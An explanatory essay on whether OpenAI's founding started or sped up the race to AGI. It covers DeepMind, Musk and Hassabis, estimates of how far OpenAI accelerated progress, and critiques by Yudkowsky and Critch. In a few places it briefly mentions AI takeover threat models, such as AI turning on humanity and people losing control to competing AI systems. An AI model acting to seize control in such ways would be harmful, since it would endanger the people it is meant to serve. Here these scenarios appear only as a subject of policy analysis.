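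DeepMind's founders had also insisted on an ethics board when they sold the company to Google. When the board met at SpaceX in 2015, Musk took part, though he was one of the most worried critics of DeepMind, then the leading laboratory. He and Altman were already discussing a laboratory of their own, and once they had launched it, Google had an obvious reason not to discuss its plans in front of him. This is the most concrete example of cooperation that OpenAI could have destroyed. But Google kept the membership secret and little came of the board, so it may not have been much use even before OpenAI was founded.

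Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had known each other for years. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, dates their first meeting to 2012 in an interview with Yascha Mounk (Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*). In a story that Hoffman quotes, Musk told Hassabis that one reason to colonise Mars was to have a refuge if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there. Both men took the danger seriously and could talk about it. A nascent spirit of cooperation might look roughly like that, but it evidently wasn't enough to make Musk trust Hassabis.

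Mallaby says that Hassabis has long wanted a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to oversee AI on behalf of many countries. According to notes on a later interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the last few years before AGI. If DeepMind had reached that stage well ahead of everyone else, it could have invited the others to join. Neither account shows that Google, which owned DeepMind, had agreed to this in 2015.

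### Was it safe to trust one company?

The plan looks different to someone who distrusts the leading company. In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an account sympathetic to both sides. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports him as saying that Hassabis meant to build AGI first with Google's resources and then use the lead to get the safety right, but that Musk, Altman and Sutskever didn't trust Hassabis with that much power, so they created a rival. Kokotajlo was not at OpenAI in 2015 and cited the emails from Musk's lawsuit as support, so his account is an interpretation of those emails rather than separate testimony.

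The emails do support Yudkowsky on the founders' fear of Hassabis. In 2017, when Musk was demanding control of OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that its goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said that Musk was worried Hassabis could create one, and that they were too (*OpenAI Email Archives*).

They then applied the argument to Musk, telling him it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. They feared that he would keep absolute control as the company got closer to AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary", as Futurism quotes them. Musk called their email "the final straw" and told them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

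Their reasoning was sound, and it also applied to Hassabis. His good intentions in 2015 did not guarantee what he, or Google, would do with a decisive lead, and a secretive ethics board was a weak safeguard. Anyone who says the world should have let DeepMind go first needs to explain who would have stopped it if it had gone wrong, and the alignment community had no good answer to that question.

But founding OpenAI did not remove the problem, and within two years the founders were accusing one of their own of wanting the power they had feared Hassabis would gain. In the model's terms, people who think a rival's success would mean dictatorship have an enmity close to 1, the value at which teams take the greatest risks. The founders could have spent their money and influence on stronger outside control of DeepMind. That might well have failed, since Google had little reason to give anything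 up, but it would not have added a competitor.

The distrust then recurred. Mallaby describes the early discussions about OpenAI as "a competitive safety thing", in which Musk and Altman promised to be more responsible than DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not safe enough. In early 2023 Musk set about founding another company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #2* that Musk had "once again decided to do the worst possible thing" by creating a competitor to OpenAI, which he had created to compete with Google.

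Commercial success drew in others who had no such worries about safety. A former climate activist, replying to Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, wrote that ChatGPT had attracted billions to AI from people who would never otherwise have looked at it. The activist added that a professor at Peking University had just told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat America to AGI. This is the best-supported part of the causal argument, and it doesn't depend on how friendly anyone was in 2015.

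### Could the laboratories still cooperate?

OpenAI tried to leave a way out of the race by promising in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called this a great start but asked who would decide whether the other project qualified. The founders seem unlikely to have chosen DeepMind while they thought its head might become a dictator.

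In its 2023 statement OpenAI went further and said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In September 2026 leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. The wish to cooperate therefore remained after OpenAI's launch and the split that produced Anthropic, which counts against the idea that the damage in 2015 was total. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

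Reducing the number of developers is much harder than reducing the hostility between them. In the simplest version of the model, teams take full precautions when their enmity, e, is no greater than µ/n, where n is the number of teams. At µ = 1, two teams take full precautions if their enmity is at most 0.5, but for five teams the limit is 0.2. Cooperation remains possible with more laboratories, but they have to trust one another more, and some of them are now in countries that also distrust each other.

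Mallaby thinks even this is less hopeless than people in Washington assume. After eight days in China, he told Mounk that leading academics and company heads there had talked to him about AI acting against human wishes. He suggested that Britain and other European countries start talking to Beijing about limits on open models. Such an agreement would be far more complicated than anything Musk and Hassabis needed to work out in 2015.

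In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky acknowledged the researcher Andrew Critch's reminder that pessimism about coordination "can be a self-fulfilling prophecy", because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. Altman's first email to Musk, in which he gave up on stopping AI, expressed this kind of pessimism.

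## Would there have been a race without OpenAI?

Altman's pessimism in 2015 included a forecast that somebody would build AGI whatever he did. If that was right, founding OpenAI could change only when AGI arrived and who built it, though both might still matter a great deal. OpenAI could have started the race, made it start earlier, or changed who competes in it.

### The competition before December 2015

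Large companies were bidding against each other for AI researchers three years before OpenAI opened. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The three, including the future OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, formed a company with no products and auctioned it that December. Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu all bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google, according to *Genius Makers*, a history of the field by the journalist Cade Metz.

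A year later Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. That May, Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's main neural-network team, and planned to spend about $300 million over five years on a laboratory in Silicon Valley.

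One reply, which is mostly right, is that these companies were competing over products and talent, and that only DeepMind was after AGI. Google and Baidu wanted better search and speech recognition, and Facebook wanted to sort photographs and posts. They had little caution to give up, since a program that labels photographs doesn't require much.

The ambition to build AGI was not enough to start a race either. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, recalls that his New York company Webmind was explicitly trying to build it in 2000. Few people with money took notice. DeepMind was different because it had Google's money after 2014 and soon had results. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the next year the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.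 OpenAI was three months old at the time of the match and had nothing to do with it.

The distinction between building products and pursuing AGI didn't last, either. The most valuable product was a general one, a language model that can write, program and answer questions about almost anything. Companies that had never cared about AGI built more and more general systems because customers wanted them, and they would probably have done so eventually without OpenAI.

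OpenAI arguably started the competition for AGI, though not the broader competition in AI. It was the first well-funded laboratory whose founders set out to reach AGI before somebody else did.

### How much sooner did OpenAI make it happen?

Much of what OpenAI used came from elsewhere. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and chips first made for video games had for years been making large neural networks cheaper to train. OpenAI's main contribution was a bet on size. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, who joined OpenAI soon after its launch and later co-founded Anthropic, describes how the lab threw "larger and larger amounts of computation at problems". He remembers walking around the office with Dario Amodei and feeling that they were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there".

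GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI had trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers, using a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed together in 2017. Their collaboration is weak evidence that OpenAI's founding had not ended cooperation between the two labs.

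Google's managers reacted to ChatGPT within weeks, declaring a "code red" in December 2022. The company announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. This is the clearest case of OpenAI making another developer hurry. Google already had a very large language model, PaLM. A commenter on Andrew Critch's post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) noted that PaLM was probably the most powerful in the world at one point, and that Google had not released it as a product.

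Google's caution would not have kept chatbots from the public for long, though. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3 appeared. Two of Meena's developers left in 2021, frustrated that Google would not release their work, and their start-up, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public two months before ChatGPT came out.

Altman also thought that rivals were close. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was a London start-up that published its models. Altman added that the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison reproduces it on his blog.

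Estimates of the overall effect vary widely, and none comes with a calculation. One commenter on Critch's post thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing something like ChatGPT. Another guessed that it would have taken three to seven years longer without OpenAI, because few organisations could have scaled up GPT-2 and fewer would have tried. This commenter called the figure "just my eyeballing". A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months.

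The guesses of six months and three to seven years conflict less than they seem to. The six-month guess is about how far Google lagged in late 2022, after years of learning from OpenAI's results. The longer guess is about a world in which OpenAI never produced those results, which is the comparison Yudkowsky's claim requires.

The largest number in circulation is the twelve-year shift in the Metaculus forecast that Alexander cited in 2023, though he suspected it was an overreaction. Even a fully justified change in a forecast would not measure acceleration. Suppose superintelligence was always going to arrive in 2031, but forecasters expected it in 2043. A good chatbot would lead them to correct their forecast by twelve years, even if OpenAI had not changed the real date. Some of the Metaculus shift must have been this kind of correction, but nobody has shown how much.

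The commenter who guessed three to seven years also explained why people disagree so much. If the price of computing is all that matters, AGI will arrive when chips become cheap enough. In that case, OpenAI only made the early, weaker systems appear sooner, which gives safety researchers something to study and everyone else a warning. If progress depends on somebody having the right ideas and paying to test them, OpenAI completed one step early and drew people into looking for the next, so AGI itself will come sooner. The commenter thought reality was closer to the second case.

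Even then, a delay in the first good chatbot would not have delayed AGI by the same amount. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a company that discovers the value of scale five years late can buy four times as much computing for the same money. It would pass through the early stages faster, leaving people less time to learn from weak systems before strong ones arrive.

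Another commenter doubted that the lost years were worth much. The commenter's reasoning was that earlier alignment research tended to picture an AI that worked like an ordinary computer program, so most of the work done before researchers understood language models would have been a dead end. Yudkowsky would disagree. The journalist Kelsey Piper says he thought the best hope was an AI whose makers understood from the ground up why it made each decision, and that large language models are "just the exact opposite of that" (The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025)). On his view, OpenAI's success also pulled the field towards a kind of AI that nobody understands. But Google was working on the same kind of system, so OpenAI is only partly to blame for that.

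This evidence fits an acceleration of one to a few years better than no acceleration or twelve years of it. Losing that time matters a lot if alignment researchers would have used it well, but much less if they needed the language models to make progress.

### The founding, the turn to profit and ChatGPT

The OpenAI of 2015 could not have done this alone. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten who knew the people worried about AI risk at the time recalls that OpenAI began by asking charities in that field for money. The contributor writes that without more computing power, OpenAI would have become irrelevant and "totally dominated by Google DeepMind". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and that July Microsoft invested $1 billion. GPT-2 came before Microsoft's investment, but GPT-3 depended on the kind of computing that the investment paid for.

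The release of ChatGPT explains even more of the investment that followed. GPT-3 had been available to programmers for more than two years, and most investors and governments had ignored it. ChatGPT's release probably did more than any other event to turn a contest among a few laboratories into a race that heads of government talk about, and OpenAI does not seem to have expected such a response.

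None of this helps OpenAI in a comparison with a world where it never existed, because it could not have turned to profit or released a chatbot without being founded. The turn to profit was also connected to the founders' original aim. They had set out to keep Google from winning, and they would have failed if they had stayed small and let DeepMind pull ahead. But these later events do matter for Yudkowsky's claim that he saw on launch day that humanity probably would not survive. In December 2015 Google had not yet invented the Transformer, and the same contributor says it was "kind of crazy" then to expect any profit from AI. Yudkowsky may have judged the founders' attitude correctly, but he could not have known how much their laboratory would matter.

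### Did OpenAI put more careful people in front?

The best-known defence of OpenAI from inside the AI safety community comes from Critch, who once worked at MIRI and is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%. He still thought OpenAI had reduced the risk, mainly by releasing products that were useful enough for people to take seriously and whose faults showed them what could go wrong. This let people discuss the danger in concrete terms. He also praised OpenAI's testimony to Congress and its charter, which he thought led its staff and the public to put great pressure on the company to behave well. He argued that attacking the most forthcoming laboratory would teach the others to say less.

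Critch's main fear makes this more surprising. He gave a single out-of-control AI a 15–25% chance of causing human extinction, but he gave a slower process about a 50% chance. In that process, many AI systems, each obedient to its owner, compete until people lose control of the economy. Someone with that fear might be expected to object to another competitor. But Critch hoped for regulation, which he thought was unlikely yet worth pursuing, and which requires the public to understand the problem.

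Some of the people who replied to Critch agreed. One called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to the discussion of AI risk in well over a decade. Others thought he was giving OpenAI credit for acting in its own interest, since almost any company with an impressive new product would have sold it. They also pointed out that the same publicity had brought in a lot of investment, most of it for making AI more powerful. Critch wanted the government to consider banning Microsoft from training large models at all, but OpenAI had supplied Microsoft with its technology.

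The commenter who guessed three to seven years made the fairest attempt to weigh OpenAI's merits against the lost time. The commenter gave OpenAI credit for its charter, its unusual structure and its willingness to write about the danger, and thought it was perhaps better than 90% of the companies that might have taken its place. But the commenter did not think this made up for the lost time.

Critch's faith in the charter and the staff now looks misplaced. Six months after he wrote, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he was chief executive again within five days. The staff did put tremendous pressure on the company, but they used that pressure to defeat the board that was supposed to restrain it.

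OpenAI employed some excellent safety researchers early on, including Amodei, Olah and Christiano, but they could probably have done similar work at DeepMind, and all three had left by mid-2021. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling superintelligence, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Those who left to found Anthropic took their concern for safety with them, and they also gave OpenAI another strong competitor. Someone replying to Critch argued that anyone who thinks Anthropic has done more good than OpenAI must believe its founders had strong enough reasons for leaving OpenAI to outweigh the harm to coordination. They added that the public had seen little evidence of those reasons.

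A broader argument is that without DeepMind and OpenAI, companies with no interest in the dangers of AGI would be leading the field. Microsoft, Facebook and Google's own research teams had the money and the skills, and they might well have treated safety as a matter of handling customer complaints. This is a good argument for having both laboratories rather than neither, but a weaker defence of OpenAI alone, because DeepMind's founders were already worried about AGI and already ahead.

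It regains some force from what happened to DeepMind inside Google. In 2026 Google agreed to let the American Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons, and one employee, Alex Turner, resigned after trying to stop it. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls this "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing of the kind would happen. Any lead DeepMind gained would sooner or later have become Google's. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis now worries about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, in what he calls the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history.

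### Did Yudkowsky speed up AGI himself?

In a tweet on 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (Smoking Robot (2023)). He credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a part in the decision to start OpenAI. He also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, which was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky regards the acceleration as a catastrophe.

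The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that Yudkowsky himself helped AGI companies get funding. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, both spoke there in 2010. Afterwards Hassabis asked Thiel for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million in DeepMind. Yudkowsky's writing also persuaded Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that AGI could be catastrophic. Tallinn invested in DeepMind in 2011 and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021.

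As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence to end poverty and death. In 2001 he started a mailing list whose stated subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity," the point at which AI begins to redesign itself. By then he was already urging caution on others. Goertzel says that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think much harder about safety, and showed off a new programming language of his own on the same visit.

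People closer to Yudkowsky accept part of the charge. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the alignment and rationalist communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought AGI a good deal closer. He said he would feel better about a world with none of the three, though he was quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted him in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) and found the same influence remarkable and worthy of respect. In a 2021 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy relayed, without endorsing it, the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI.

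Torres goes further and thinks there probably wouldn't be a race at all without the people warning of doom. That is hard to reconcile with the bidding for Hinton's company, or with the Transformer, which Google's engineers built to improve translation. Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, so he had more than one route to people trying to build AGI. The former climate activist who replied to Akash wrote that, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the AGI race, but the dispute is about those counterfactuals. If Thiel had said no, Hassabis would probably have found another investor, perhaps a year later and on worse terms.

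The defence that another investor would have funded DeepMind doesn't help Yudkowsky much, because by the same reasoning another company would probably have scaled up language models without OpenAI. And if OpenAI's launch in 2015 could ruin humanity's chances, the 2010 conference that helped DeepMind get its first money could also have done serious damage. He could say that he was warning people while Musk and Altman were building, but in 2021 he judged everyone at the launch by the net effect of their lives, regardless of their intentions.

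Yudkowsky has said little in reply to the charge. He came closest in an interview at a rationalist gathering in 2024, which The TED AI Show later broadcast. Julia Longoria asked whether he was gratified that his ideas had reached the mainstream. He said that they had done so in catastrophic circumstances and that he had been trying to stop things from going terribly, adding, "I did not get the thing I wanted."

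Piper thinks Yudkowsky was making two claims, that superintelligence is possible and that nobody should build it until they know how to do it safely, and that many people accepted only the first. She calls this "kind of predictable". Mounk told Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, that the same thing had happened at DeepMind and OpenAI, where people who feared the technology set out to build it. Mallaby agreed. If warnings about AGI reliably make people want to build it carefully themselves, it is harder to believe that Musk and Altman were the only ones who would have tried.
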